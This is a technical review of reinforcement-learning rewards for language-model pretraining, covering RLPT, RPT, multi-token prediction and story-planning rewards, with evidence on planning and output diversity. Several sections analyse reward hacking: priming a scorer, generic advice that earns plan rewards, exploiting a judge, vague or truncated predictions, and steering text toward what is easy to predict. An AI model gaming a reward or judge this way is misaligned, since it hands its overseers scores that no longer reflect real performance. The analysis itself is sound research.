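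The published RLPT model did not complete a full pass. At the same rate, its 512 training steps would have taken about 1,500 GPU hours, 30 times as many as the next-token model it is evaluated against in the main results. Its lead over that model after RLVR was only 0.94 points at this size, compared with 3.35 points at 8 billion parameters. The extra compute may therefore be more useful for larger models, but Li and colleagues don't report GPU hours for the 8-billion-parameter model.

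RLPT also outperformed next-token training on Qwen3-1.7B when both used equal GPU hours, up to about 200. Based on the reported compute figures, 200 GPU hours would allow about 67 steps of RLPT or four passes of next-token training. At least on these tests and before RLVR, RLPT's advantage therefore does not come only from using more compute.

But next-token training is a weak baseline here, since it left the model worse than the cold-start model it started from. A fairer baseline would mix some instruction examples into the documents, so that the model could learn from the text without forgetting how to answer questions. Li and colleagues also didn't repeat the equal-compute comparison after RLVR, which had narrowed RLPT's lead in the main results.

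It's also unclear whether their GPU hours include the judge. The judge gives 8,192 verdicts per training step, which would be about 72 million over a full pass, and it uses three times as many parameters per token as the model being trained. It reads only a few sentences and reasons briefly for each verdict, so it probably doesn't account for most of the compute, but leaving it out would noticeably understate RLPT's total. The smaller judges that Li and colleagues tried would reduce the problem.

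Hwang and colleagues' equal-compute test favored the baseline more, and REFINE kept a clear lead with LaCT but hardly any with DeltaNet. They gave next-token training 2,500 steps with LaCT and 1,400 with DeltaNet, against 100 for REFINE, which more than made up for REFINE's slower steps. Those steps are slow partly because the fast text-generation program they would normally use doesn't yet support these models.

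None of these experiments compares a sentence reward with a single-token reward at equal compute. Li and colleagues gave RLPT and RPT the same number of steps and rollouts, but RPT needs only a string comparison to check its answers. They don't report how long each model's thoughts were or how many GPU hours the RPT run took. If RPT used less compute per step, it could have trained for more steps with the same total compute, although more steps would help only if its performance stopped falling relative to the cold-start model.

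## Do longer targets teach planning?

A model plans when an early choice depends on something it will need much later. For example, a writer who wants the second line of a couplet to rhyme has to begin it in a way that can lead to the rhyming word. A good test for planning is to change only the later requirement and check whether the early choice changes to suit it.

Exam questions like those in the last section don't test planning directly. A model can solve a school mathematics problem by working out each step from the previous ones, and it can correct a bad start before it answers. A higher score might come from better planning, but it might also come from better arithmetic, more knowledge or fewer badly formatted answers.

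### A path with one hard step

The best-known argument against next-token prediction as a way to learn planning is based on a path-finding task that Bachmann and Nagarajan published in 2024. Each graph in the task is a star, with several arms leading out from a central node. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections, then the start and goal nodes, and has to write the path between them.

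Suppose the connections are 8→1, 5→7, 3→9, 5→2, 7→3 and 2→8, the start is 5 and the goal is 9. The path is 5, 7, 3, 9. The only decision is whether to go from 5 to 7 or to 2, and the easy way to make it is to work backwards from 9. If the goal were 1, the right first step would be 2 instead, so the task fits the definition of planning.

Teacher forcing gives most of the answer away, because the model always sees the real path so far.

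| Number to predict | Real path so far | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | Trace 9 back to 3, and 3 back to 7 |
| 3 | 5, 7 | Find the connection that starts at 7 |
| 9 | 5, 7, 3 | Find the connection that starts at 3 |

Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues. A model that learns only the shortcut has to guess the first step, at a loss of log 2 (about 0.69), and predicts the other numbers almost perfectly. Half of its paths would lead to the wrong place, even though its average loss is about 0.23 per number and would be only 0.07 if the arms were ten steps long.

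Once the model has the shortcut, it learns nothing about the goal from the later numbers. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) explains that the model must then learn the entire backward search from a single token. According to *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025), the model instead memorises the first step for each training graph. On a new graph, it picks an arm at random and follows it to the end.

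Bachmann and Nagarajan saw this failure in transformers and in Mamba, a different kind of network. In some settings they avoided it by hiding the real path during training, so that the model had to predict every number from the graph alone. But *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that this did not work consistently.

The star graph gives little reason to reward longer predictions, because a reward for the whole path would add very little. A model that can follow connections gets the whole path right exactly when its first step is right, so the reward identifies the correct arm, which log-loss on the first step already did.

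Letting the model write a thought would help much more. It could write that 3 leads to 9 and 7 leads to 3, each of which takes one lookup, and then answer 7. A single-token reward for "7" would be enough to reinforce that thought. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), which studies whether models can learn to plan without writing anything down, avoids reinforcement learning because it usually allows a model to put its reasoning into words.

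### Ordinary models can plan

The star graph is an extreme case because planning helps with only one token. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changes it into a binary tree, where the path branches at every intermediate node. The correct path so far no longer reveals the next step, so the model has to consider the goal at every step. Next-token training improved with more data and larger models on the tree, whereas on the star graph it stayed at 50% accuracy regardless of the amount of data.

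Planning can also help a model predict many of the tokens in ordinary text. For example, if a line of verse has to end in a rhyme, working out the last word early makes the words before it easier to predict, so next-token training rewards a model for doing this.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found a model planning its rhymes in advance. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, its internal activity represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote one that ended in "green".

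This result passes the test at the start of the section, because when the researchers changed only the intended ending, the words leading up to it changed too. Next-token prediction alone may not explain the planning, since Claude had also gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. But a model clearly doesn't need rewards for predicted sentences to plan a sentence.

### Predicting several tokens at once

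Multi-token prediction lengthens the target with extra output heads instead of a reward. In the version that Huang and colleagues use, all the heads share the same network. Head 1 predicts the next token, head 2 the one after that, and so on up to head k:

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ (1/k) · Σₘ log pₘ(xₜ₊ₘ | x₁, …, xₜ)

In the recipe example, head 2 has to predict "large" from "For the batter you need", without seeing "two". The chain-rule equivalence with next-token prediction therefore doesn't apply, even though all the context is real text. The model generates text using only head 1, so the other heads affect its output only through their effect on the shared network during training.

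On star graphs with two arms of five nodes each, one extra head raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. To explain why, Huang and colleagues analyse a smaller graph with the connections 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, where the model must find the path from 3 to 0. At the start of the path, head 2 must predict the goal. This prediction is easy because the goal is in the prompt, and learning it trains the network's first layer to attend to the goal. The second layer can then search for the number that leads to 0, which is 6.

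Next-token prediction entangles the training signals for the two layers, which makes this two-part procedure hard to learn. The proof covers a simplified two-layer transformer, but Huang and colleagues saw similar attention patterns in an eight-layer transformer trained on larger star graphs.

They also tried two harder puzzles, Countdown and 3-SAT. In Countdown, the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. In both, an early choice can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

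| Tokens predicted at each position | Countdown accuracy (%) | 3-SAT accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.27 | 10.40 |
| 2 | 60.36 | 28.17 |
| 3 | 63.20 | 69.50 |
| 5 | 62.75 | 82.83 |
| 7 | 64.93 | 87.47 |

The benefit of a longer target depends heavily on the puzzle. It is very large for 3-SAT and small for Countdown, where next-token training already did fairly well.

### Predicting a summary of the future

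The extra heads have to predict exact tokens, which is difficult when many wordings would be acceptable. Some newer methods instead predict a vector that summarises the upcoming text. In one such method, Future Summaries, a separate model reads documents from right to left, so its hidden state at any point describes the text that follows. The main model learns to predict that hidden state from the text before that point.

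*LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for a second model by using a small extra network to predict the main model's own hidden state a few tokens later. This network adds at most 1% to the parameters. The paper compares the method with the alternatives on models of about 1.5 billion parameters. For Countdown, the table shows each method's best result across the prediction distances tried. For mathematics and programming, a problem counts as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

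| Training | Countdown | School mathematics | Programming, fine-tuned | 22 general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | 46.4 | 42.0 | 11.4 | 40.4 |
| Extra heads, simple version | 58.9 | 41.9 | 16.4 | 39.9 |
| Extra modules, as in DeepSeek-V3 | 55.4 | 39.2 | 2.5 | 35.8 |
| Future Summaries | 34.9 | 41.2 | 15.6 | 40.3 |
| LightMTP, single target | 56.7 | 43.8 | 12.6 | 40.1 |

The simple heads gained 12.5 points on Countdown and nothing on school mathematics, so a method can improve planning without improving exam scores. The reverse could also happen, so the exam results for RLPT and RPT are a poor guide to planning.

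Czinczoll and colleagues also checked whether the Countdown gains came from planning. They counted how often the target was still reachable after each equation. For example, if the numbers are 2, 3 and 10 and the target is 50, the equation 2 × 3 = 6 is correct, but 6 and 10 can't make 50. Starting with 2 + 3 = 5 keeps the target reachable, because 5 × 10 = 50. Models with extra heads, and both versions of LightMTP, kept the target reachable more often than the next-token model from the first equation onwards.

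The programming gains are less clearly due to planning. Models trained on longer targets made fewer errors such as undefined names and broken syntax. Czinczoll and colleagues attribute this reduction to better local consistency, not necessarily to a better understanding of the task.

It's too early to conclude that predicting summaries doesn't teach planning. Future Summaries improved programming, and it predicted the last word of short stories slightly better than next-token training did. Its low Countdown score is an average of three runs that reached 39.2%, 17.7% and 47.7%, and two of them became unstable late in training. Czinczoll and colleagues also reimplemented the rival methods, and their versions differ in places from the published designs.

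### Rewarding a plan for the next chapter

The most direct attempt to train planning with a reward uses novels. Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, have a model reason about a story and write a detailed plan for the next chapter. A frozen copy of the starting model then measures how much the plan helps to predict the chapter that the novelist actually wrote. If PPL is the chapter's perplexity, the improvement is:

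I = [1 − PPL(chapter | story information, plan) / PPL(chapter | story information)] × 100

This is the likelihood lift from the section on judging predictions, expressed as a percentage. For example, if a plan lowers the perplexity from 20 to 19.7, the improvement is 1.5%. The reward depends on which band the improvement falls into.

| Improvement | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05% | 0 |
| 0.05% to just under 1% | 0.5 |
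| 1% to just under 2% | 0.9 |
| 2% or more | 1 |

The lowest thresholds are lenient because, before training, plans made the real chapters slightly less predictable on average (−0.06%). A 2% improvement raises the average log-probability by only 0.02 per token, but the training chapters average about 2,450 tokens, so a whole chapter becomes roughly e⁵⁰ times more probable.

The scoring model predicts each token with the real chapter up to that point as context, which partly recreates the star graph's problem. Once the opening paragraphs have shown who is present and what has gone wrong, much of what follows is predictable without the plan, so the plan is rewarded only for what it adds to those paragraphs.

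The data came from 30 novels published in or after 2024, divided into 22 for training, four for validation and four for testing. After filtering, these gave 1,004 training chapters and 181 test chapters. The model reads the previous chapter but only a summary of earlier ones, along with descriptions of three main characters, a sketch of the entire story and a short synopsis of the chapter it has to plan. For one chapter of Liz Moore's *The God of the Woods*, the synopsis includes the sentence "Peter tells Carl that his son is missing."

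The model therefore already has the main events of the chapter and roughly how the book ends, so it has to fill in an outline rather than work out where the story is going. Filling in an outline can still require planning, for instance if a scene has to prepare for a later revelation. But such preparation can raise the reward only if the novelist put it in the same chapter.

### Did readers prefer the planned chapters?

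After training, the starting model wrote chapters from the plans, and people who work in creative writing compared the chapters in pairs. Gurung and Lapata collected 20 judgements for each comparison. The wins and losses below leave out ties and are calculated from their reported percentages for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Quality | Trained plan against no plan | Trained plan against untrained plan |
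|---|---|---|
| Overall | 13–4 | 11–6 |
| Creativity | 13–3 | 12–5 |
| Language | 12–3 | 10–7 |
| Plot | 9–8 | 10–6 |
| Development | 9–8 | 10–5 |
| Characters | 7–8 | 8–5 |

Readers liked the chapters with trained plans better overall. If they had no preference, a result at least as lopsided as 13–4 would occur about 5% of the time, and one at least as lopsided as 11–6 about a third of the time. The 13–4 result is therefore fairly good evidence that having a trained plan helps, but the 11–6 result is weak evidence that the training itself helps. Readers also often disagreed with one another. When three of them judged the same pairs in a preliminary test, their agreement on overall quality was only 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

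Better planning should mainly improve plot. Compared with no plan, however, the trained plans improved creativity and language but were almost even on plot. Untrained plans did better on plot, beating no plan 13–5. With so few judgements, this difference may be due to chance, but the results provide no evidence that the reward taught the model to construct better plots.

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same chapters did much worse. The fine-tuned model's chapters lost 17 of 20 comparisons with the untrained model's because they were repetitive, which Gurung and Lapata attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. With a 3-billion-parameter model, trained plans beat no plan by only 9 comparisons to 8.

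Training raised the average improvement in perplexity in all four genres they examined.

| Genre | Untrained plan (%) | Trained plan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| Fantasy | 0.50 | 1.11 |
| Romance | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Historical fiction | −0.33 | 0.60 |

Readers preferred the trained plan to no plan in all five science-fiction comparisons, while in romance each won two. But all five science-fiction chapters came from one novel, so the result could reflect that book rather than the genre.

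Across 60 comparisons, the improvement in perplexity, which serves as the reward, correlated modestly with readers' preferences (0.33), so a plan can be rewarded without being good.

### When general advice earned the reward

The follow-up study on the same task, *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata, 2025), found that the original reward led the model to write repetitive, general advice. In one plan, the model wrote several times that the chapter was important and that it ended with the reader eager to know what would happen next. Remarks like these can make almost any chapter a little more predictable.

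Their solution is to subtract half the improvement that the same plan brings to a random chapter from another book:

R = I(real next chapter) − 0.5 · I(random chapter)

General advice that improves both chapters by 1% now gets a reward of 0.5, while a specific plan that improves the real chapter by 1% and doesn't affect the other gets 1. All the plans in a GRPO group are scored against the same random chapter, so an unusually easy or hard chapter doesn't make the comparison unfair.

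Plans became much more varied, and the ratio of distinct words to total words rose from 0.046 to 0.136. In the new plan for the same chapter of *The God of the Woods*, Louise answers an officer's questions sarcastically while she worries about her brother. On this stricter measure, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the average score from 0.067 to 0.666.

The study's main aim was to make reasoning use less compute by replacing some of the written thought with lists of numbers that the model feeds back to itself. The version that did this scored 0.478 with about a quarter as many tokens as the ordinary version, and readers ranked its chapters second, behind those from ordinary reinforcement learning.

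Gurung and colleagues didn't ask readers to compare plans from the old and new rewards. The new reward clearly makes plans more specific to their book, but a plan can be specific without preparing for anything later. General advice also still earns half credit, so the model has some incentive to write it.

### Predicting the results of actions

A model that can predict the consequences of a series of actions could use those predictions to choose between plans. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) train such a world model on science experiments, text-adventure games and a simulated company. For the company, the model reads the company's history and up to ten weeks of decisions about price, capacity and spending, then predicts the company's state at the end of that period.

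First the model writes down the current state as a list of facts. For each action, it writes only the facts that change, and a program applies these changes to the list. The model finally turns the last list into a prediction of what the company's report will say. GRPO trains all three stages with this reward:

reward = format · (α₁ · accuracy + α₂ · predictive gain + α₃ · intermediate accuracy)

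The format term is zero if the output is malformed, and the α's are weights. Predictive gain is the amount by which the prediction beats one the model makes directly from the raw history, or zero if it doesn't beat it. This baseline affects the advantages because the gain can't fall below zero, unlike in *RLP*, where a shared baseline cancelled out. For intermediate accuracy, the model also predicts a report from the list of facts after each earlier action, and the program averages the scores.

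Wang and colleagues added the parts one at a time. The score for the company is 100 minus the average percentage error in predicting cash, two kinds of customer and open issues, with each error capped at 100%. Sensitivity measures how much closer a prediction is to the outcome of the actions the model saw than to the outcomes of other actions. The baseline for this measure is a forecaster that ignores actions.

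| Training | Average score | Score ten weeks ahead | Sensitivity to actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating examples from GPT-5.2 | 83.49 | 75.21 | 0.000 |
| + GRPO for accuracy | 84.86 | 76.76 | 0.000 |
| + predictive gain | 86.58 | 80.98 | 0.000 |
| + intermediate accuracy | 87.35 | 81.73 | 0.024 |

Predictive gain raised accuracy more than the intermediate reward did, especially over ten weeks, but only the intermediate reward made the predictions depend measurably on the actions. Companies often change little, so a model can score well without giving much weight to managers' decisions. Such a model would be useless for planning because it would predict similar results for every plan.

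The sensitivity is real but weak. In one example, a company with $811,000 spent heavily on growth and had only $250,000 left after ten weeks. The full model predicted that it would have $595,000 left, a fall less than two-fifths as large as the actual one. When the company cut costs or carried on as before, the prediction was within $2,000 of the actual figure, but the company's cash barely changed in either case.

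The full model also did better over long horizons than one that predicts a single step and feeds the result back into itself. Ten weeks ahead, the full model scored 81.73 and the one-step model scored 70.28. In the text adventures, however, the one-step model was better at predicting one or five steps ahead. Wang and colleagues give the model its actions instead of letting it choose them, and they leave open whether its predictions would lead to better decisions.

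### Planning or better prediction?

The experiments with star graphs, rhyming couplets and Countdown puzzles provide evidence of planning, because in each case an early choice depends on a later requirement, but none of them used a reward for predicting a longer stretch of text. The experiments with novels and the simulated company did use rewards for long targets, but the results were better prediction and some chapters that readers preferred, rather than evidence of planning. The intermediate reward comes closest to planning because it made predictions depend on future actions, as planning requires.

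The clearest evidence that longer targets teach planning comes from models that cannot write out their reasoning before answering. Models that can may benefit less, because they can already plan in that text.

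## What behaviour do these rewards favour?

A reward for matching the real text teaches a model to commit to the most likely continuation, even when others are plausible. Suppose that the next sentence gives the length of the closure in half of all stories like the bridge story, explains the cracks in 30%, and gives the cost of repairs in 20%. A model that predicts these topics in their real proportions matches the document with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, while a model that always predicts the closure matches it with probability 0.5.

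Reinforcement learning moves a model from the first habit to the second. If the model starts from the real proportions, the average reward is 0.38, so before any division by the standard deviation the average advantage is +0.12 for the closure, −0.08 for the cracks and −0.18 for the cost. Training therefore makes the model predict the cracks less often, even though they are the right prediction in nearly a third of stories. As the model predicts the closure more often, the average reward rises towards 0.5 and the rewards for the other two topics fall further below it. GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight, but training still favours the closure in this example.

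Log-loss instead favours predicting the real proportions, which gives an average loss of 1.03, compared with 2.31 for putting 98% on the closure and 1% on each of the others. Likelihood rewards do the same, which is why RLP's reward penalised an overconfident thought that RPT's favoured. The two kinds of reward conflict only when reasoning can't remove the uncertainty. If the context is enough to infer that this writer will explain the cracks next, both favour a thought that makes that inference.

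### How much variety do models lose?

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) calls this narrowing mode collapse. Training that maximises only the average reward concentrates the model on a few high-scoring responses and makes others that are just as good less likely. Equally good answers earn the same reward, but the model can maximise the average without producing all of them, so chance can decide which one it keeps.

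*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) describes a model built to answer database questions in five styles. The researchers sampled 32 answers to each question. The model used all five styles before reinforcement learning with GRPO, but gave most of its answers in one style afterward.

GRPO's usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model didn't prevent this. The penalty, reverse KL, averages log(π/π_start) over the trained model's answers. If the five styles were equally common at first and the model now uses only one, the penalty is log 5, or 1.61, its maximum here. Forward KL averages log(π_start/π) over the starting model's answers, so abandoned styles still count. If four of the five styles fall to one in a million each, forward KL is about 9.4, and it keeps growing as they get rarer. Switching to forward KL preserved much more of the variety. Dong and colleagues set the drift penalty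 to zero in RPT, and Li and colleagues left it out of the first version of RLPT, so neither method had even the weaker protection of reverse KL.

A model's outputs can become less varied in meaning while their wording stays varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows several models through their training stages. In one of them, reinforcement learning with checked answers removed 37% of the original model's diversity on school mathematics problems. Measures of varied meaning generally fell, while a measure of varied wording stayed level or rose. A sentence reward could well produce the same pattern, since a judge that accepts any paraphrase gives the model no reason to narrow its phrasing. The loss also depends on which tasks are rewarded. Another model, RL-Zero, received no reward for creative writing and kept about 100% of its original diversity there,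 though its stories won only about half of their comparisons.

The nearest measurement for RLPT itself is the chance of solving an exam problem at least once in eight attempts. The table shows this chance, in per cent, for Qwen3-4B before and after RLPT. Both models had the cold start, and neither had RLVR.

| Test | One attempt | At least one success in eight |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 83.6 → 87.4 | 95.0 → 95.3 |
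| AMC23 | 65.9 → 77.1 | 91.8 → 92.1 |
| Minerva | 38.2 → 40.1 | 54.1 → 54.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.6 → 27.2 | 40.3 → 45.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.9 → 27.2 | 39.5 → 40.9 |

Li and colleagues take the rise in both columns as evidence that RLPT improves exploration as well as accuracy. But the right-hand column rises less than the left on every test. Some of that is a ceiling effect, since scores on MATH500 and AMC23 were already above 90%. On AIME 2025, though, the one-attempt score rose by 5.3 points and the eight-attempt score by 1.4, which is less than half a problem. RLPT seems mostly to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve some of the time. After RLVR, the eight-attempt score on AMC23 was slightly lower with RLPT (93.5%) than without it (94.3%).

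We can learn little about the bridge example from these figures, because an exam problem has one right answer and a model loses nothing by giving only that answer. A direct test would be to sample many predictions for the same passage before and after training, and count the different meanings each time.

A match reward at least concentrates the model on the continuation that is most common in real text. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) studied rewards that don't depend on real text, such as a point for agreeing with the majority of the model's own answers. It found that these rewards strengthen whatever preferences the model already has. A model that wrongly thought the cracks were the likeliest topic would end up always predicting the cracks. In the paper's experiments, performance rose and then collapsed with every such reward tried. The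 paper puts RPT, RLPT and RLP in a separate class because real text supplies the correct answer, but the only external reward it tested was a different one, in which the model checks its own answers.

### Stopping early and staying vague

RLPT's prefix rule adds an incentive to stop early. Suppose the model estimates a 50% chance that the next sentence says the bridge will stay closed, a 20% chance that it also says the closure will last six weeks, and a 10% chance that the story then mentions the ferry. By these estimates, the model is most likely to earn the reward if it predicts only that the bridge will stay closed.

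| Prediction | Expected reward, strict rule | Expected reward, prefix rule |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge will stay closed. | 0 | 0.5 |
| The bridge will stay closed for six weeks. | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| The bridge will stay closed for six weeks, so drivers must use the ferry. | 0 | 0.1 |

Under the prefix rule, each extra statement might be wrong and can never increase the reward, so the model has an incentive to make fewer statements. The strict rule removes this incentive, but it rejects correct predictions that continue into the next sentence.

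These rewards could similarly favour vague predictions. "The bridge will be affected for some time" is true of nearly every way the story could continue. A perfect judge would reject it because it doesn't mean the same thing as the real text, but judges make mistakes. If the best specific prediction succeeds 50% of the time, a vague one earns more reward only if the judge wrongly accepts it more than half the time. If the best specific prediction succeeds 10% of the time, which is roughly RLPT's average, an 11% acceptance rate is enough. The incentive to be vague is therefore strongest on passages that are hard to predict.

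The judge's instructions address vagueness more than early stopping. In the first version of RLPT, the judge had to check that the prediction expresses "exactly the same semantic content" as the beginning of the real text. The later version also rules out summaries. The first version's instructions set no minimum length. The model is prompted to produce a sentence, but the reward doesn't enforce this.

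Neither habit has shown up in published results. Early in RLPT's development, the model had the opposite fault and wrote too much. Responses also became longer under the prefix rule, but a response includes the thought, so the prediction itself could have become shorter. A likelihood reward doesn't carry this risk, because the program chooses how much of the real text to score.

### How does the reasoning change?

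Dong and colleagues looked for changes in reasoning by measuring how many responses contained certain phrases. They compared 200 responses from the RPT model as it predicted tokens with 200 from the original model as it solved mathematics problems. Phrases classed as hypothesis were 161.8% more common in the RPT model's responses, and those classed as deduction were 26.2% more common. The original model more often used phrases about breaking a problem down. Dong and colleagues conclude that predicting tokens draws out a qualitatively different kind of inference.

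The comparison changes both the training and the task. Someone guessing the next word of a document will say "probably" more often than someone solving an equation, and the hypothesis list has only two phrases, "probably" and "something like". The prompt also asks for the "most probable next token". The deduction words include "finally" and "logically", but one published thought uses "what would logically come next" to describe how documents usually go. Counting the same phrases in the original model's attempts to predict tokens would show how much of the difference came from training.

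The published thoughts are more informative than the counts. In one, which contains very little mathematics, the model has to continue a lesson on vectors after the words "we can go over some". It lists "examples", "steps" and "methods" as common continuations, discusses whether a new section is about to begin, and notes that the document uses headings. Much of another thought is about whether the next token is a space, a full stop or a formatting symbol. An example from RLPT has more substance. The model summarises a Fourier transform calculation, predicts that the solution will now combine its two parts, checks a special case and writes down the resulting formula, although part of the thought is still about how solutions normally end.

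A model's thoughts often get longer during training, which people sometimes take as a sign of deeper reasoning. Tan and colleagues at Meta saw this too, using a method similar to RLPT. A large model, gpt-oss-120b, first inserted thoughts into ordinary documents, and Llama 3 8B learned to imitate them. Llama then wrote its own thoughts and continuations, and gpt-oss-120b gave a point for each continuation that matched the real one well enough. The reward and the length of the thoughts rose together.

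Training with the match reward also raised test scores. After RLVR, the model that had only imitated thoughts averaged 33.5% on five reasoning tests, and the one that had also trained with the match reward averaged 37.9%. More imitation training instead gave 34.8%. But the same procedure barely helped Qwen3-8B, a much stronger model to begin with. Without RLVR, its average on the five tests rose from 59.0% to 59.5%.

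The length of a model's thoughts seems to depend on what the training makes worthwhile. Thoughts became much shorter when Tian and colleagues rewarded the model for keeping to a budget, and almost vanished when the reward was the log-probability of a long proof.

### Shortcuts in the thought

A likelihood reward measures whether a thought makes the real text more probable, however it does so. Dong and colleagues say that this kind of reward, as Quiet-STaR uses it, tends to teach the model to repeat the target token in its thought. The model can't see the target, so it has to guess. If the thought states a guess, the model will copy it, which earns a high reward whenever the guess is right.

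Ordinarily, the losses from wrong guesses would outweigh the gains from right ones. Suppose that naming one of the three topics in the thought raises its probability to 0.9 and leaves 0.05 for each of the others. If the model names topics in their real proportions, the average log-probability of the real one falls from −1.03 to −1.90. However, Quiet-STaR ignored negative rewards to keep training stable, so it reinforced lucky guesses without penalising wrong ones. This may explain the habit, though Dong and colleagues mention it only in passing and give no measurements. RPT's reward ignores the content of the thought, so repetition alone earns nothing, but an empty thought followed by a lucky answer still earns the reward.

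Another shortcut is to prime the scorer by writing text that improves its predictions in general without forecasting anything specific. The novel-planning models did this during training when they wrote general advice about suspense.

Ranard used a fine-tuned scorer to test how much priming could achieve on the equation benchmark. Fine-tuning changes the scorer's parameters, whereas a clever string can change only its input, so this control should capture most of what generic priming could gain. GPT-5.5's forecasts beat the control, which suggests that they carried information about the particular equation. GPT-5.4 nano's forecasts did not beat it.

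The weaker model's failure is the more worrying result for training. If a model's honest forecasts earn less reward than good priming, reinforcement learning may teach it priming first. Qwen3-1.7B, which researchers have used in many of the experiments with these rewards, is presumably an even weaker forecaster.

Ranard's control does not test two kinds of attack. A model could combine a real forecast with some priming, or find an odd string that exploits one particular scorer. Either attack could raise scores only so far, since with GPT-5.5 about 16% of forecasts already score close to the maximum. Without any reinforcement learning on the benchmark, both remain risks rather than observed behaviour.

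The text given to the model can also reveal the answer. Ranard dropped 17 equations whose endings appeared word for word in the preceding text, but kept partial repeats because real papers reuse their expressions. The gap-filling task in the first version of RLPT was more vulnerable to this problem because the model also saw the sentence after the gap, which in a mathematical solution may restate the missing result.

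When a judge model sets the reward, the trained model can take a shortcut by writing whatever the judge scores highly, as seems to have happened in the dialogue experiment by Gandhi and colleagues.

### Rewarding better text instead of the real text

All these rewards treat the document as the right answer, even if it is badly written, false or offensive, but the 128-token method of Tan and colleagues does not. In the main experiments, the model writes 16 continuations of each passage, and a judge scores them, in some cases alongside the real one. For quality, the judge compares every pair of the model's continuations, 120 in all, and each one's score is the share of its comparisons that it wins. For factual accuracy, a continuation also gets 1 point if it contains no made-up claims, half a point if it might contain some, and no points if it clearly does.

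They trained the model with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the best candidate relative to the worst. Unlike GRPO, DPO can learn from text that the model didn't write, which is useful early on. When they trained a model from scratch, its own attempts were poor at first and the judge mostly chose real or rewritten text. Later the judge chose the model's attempts more and more often.

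The table shows the main results for the 1.4-billion-parameter model, in per cent. Each row is a separate training run with its own criterion.

| Criterion | Original model | More next-token training | Judge's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (wins against the original model) | 50.0 | 49.0 | 86.3 |
| Factual accuracy | 42.3 | 44.0 | 57.6 |
| Safety | 76.9 | 75.5 | 91.1 |

In the first two rows, gpt-oss-120b gave the rewards in training and also judged most of the final tests, so the trained model may partly have learned to produce what that judge scores highly. Tan and colleagues also trained with a different judge, a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama, but kept gpt-oss-120b for the final test. With eight rollouts, the resulting model won 72.1% of comparisons, against 84.3% when gpt-oss-120b was the judge in both training and testing, so about two-thirds of the gain remained. Scores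 also rose on tests that need no judge, but by less. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, the two scores rose by 5.3 and 6.6 points, while the overall factuality average rose by 15.3 points.

A model can score well on one criterion while producing useless text. In one of their failed variants, they fine-tuned the model on one of its own continuations at a time, with no judge to choose between them. The model ended up writing meaningless strings of words and symbols, which won only 2% of quality comparisons but scored 99.5% for safety, higher than any successful version.

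### Whose standards does the model learn?

This method teaches a model the judge's standards, instead of the writers' habits it would learn by matching documents. Those standards come from the judge's own training and from whoever wrote its instructions. The judge must decide whether a text is safe, but its instructions do not define the word. To train the Llama judge, Tan and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama to label texts as safe or unsafe, and kept only those on which eight of its verdicts agreed. The 1.4-billion-parameter model therefore learned a standard of safety that the judge had learned from the larger Llama. For quality, the larger Llama deliberately worsened real continuations, and the judge learned to prefer the originals.

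Judges also have less obvious preferences. Before fine-tuning, the Llama judge favoured continuations that felt complete over those that fitted the context better. In training on 128-token fragments, this preference would have taught the model to wrap up every passage early. Tan and colleagues noticed the problem by reading the judgments, and fine-tuning the judge helped fix it.

They also ask whether people always want safe text. A film script may need a villain who says vicious things, and a model that always avoids vicious language can't write that villain. They suggest training the model for both cases, with a special token that switches the safe behaviour on or off, and think this may be better than removing the ability to write unsafe text.

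In a later experiment, the model was also trained to judge its own text. When it wrote eight continuations and used its own verdicts to choose one, 98.2% of the chosen continuations were safe, compared with 99.4% when gpt-oss-120b chose. By then the model had largely learned the judge's standard, including any mistakes in it.

### Could a model steer text towards what is easy to predict?

Some AI safety researchers worry that a model scored on longer stretches of text could learn to steer events towards whatever it can predict, making its own job easier. They discuss this in terms of myopia, or short-sightedness. The forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* separates three meanings of the word, and ordinary language models are myopic in only one.

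Language models already anticipate later tokens, because the next token often depends on them. Training also makes models prepare for later tokens. When a model processes "The Eiffel Tower", it starts to retrieve facts such as the tower's location, although the next word is almost certainly "is". But ordinary training doesn't reward a model for choosing words that would make the rest of the text easier to predict, because the document is already fixed and the model's predictions can't change it.

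Sentence rewards weaken this conclusion in one respect, even with fixed documents. Suppose 30% of stories like the one about the bridge continue with "Officials declined to comment." The other 70% continue with one of ten equally likely sentences that all begin with "The" but have different meanings. A single-token reward favours "The", which is right 70% of the time. A sentence reward favours "Officials declined to comment", which is right 30% of the time, while each of the other ten sentences is right only 7% of the time. The model learns to begin with "Officials", which is probably the wrong word, because the rest of that sentence is easy to predict.

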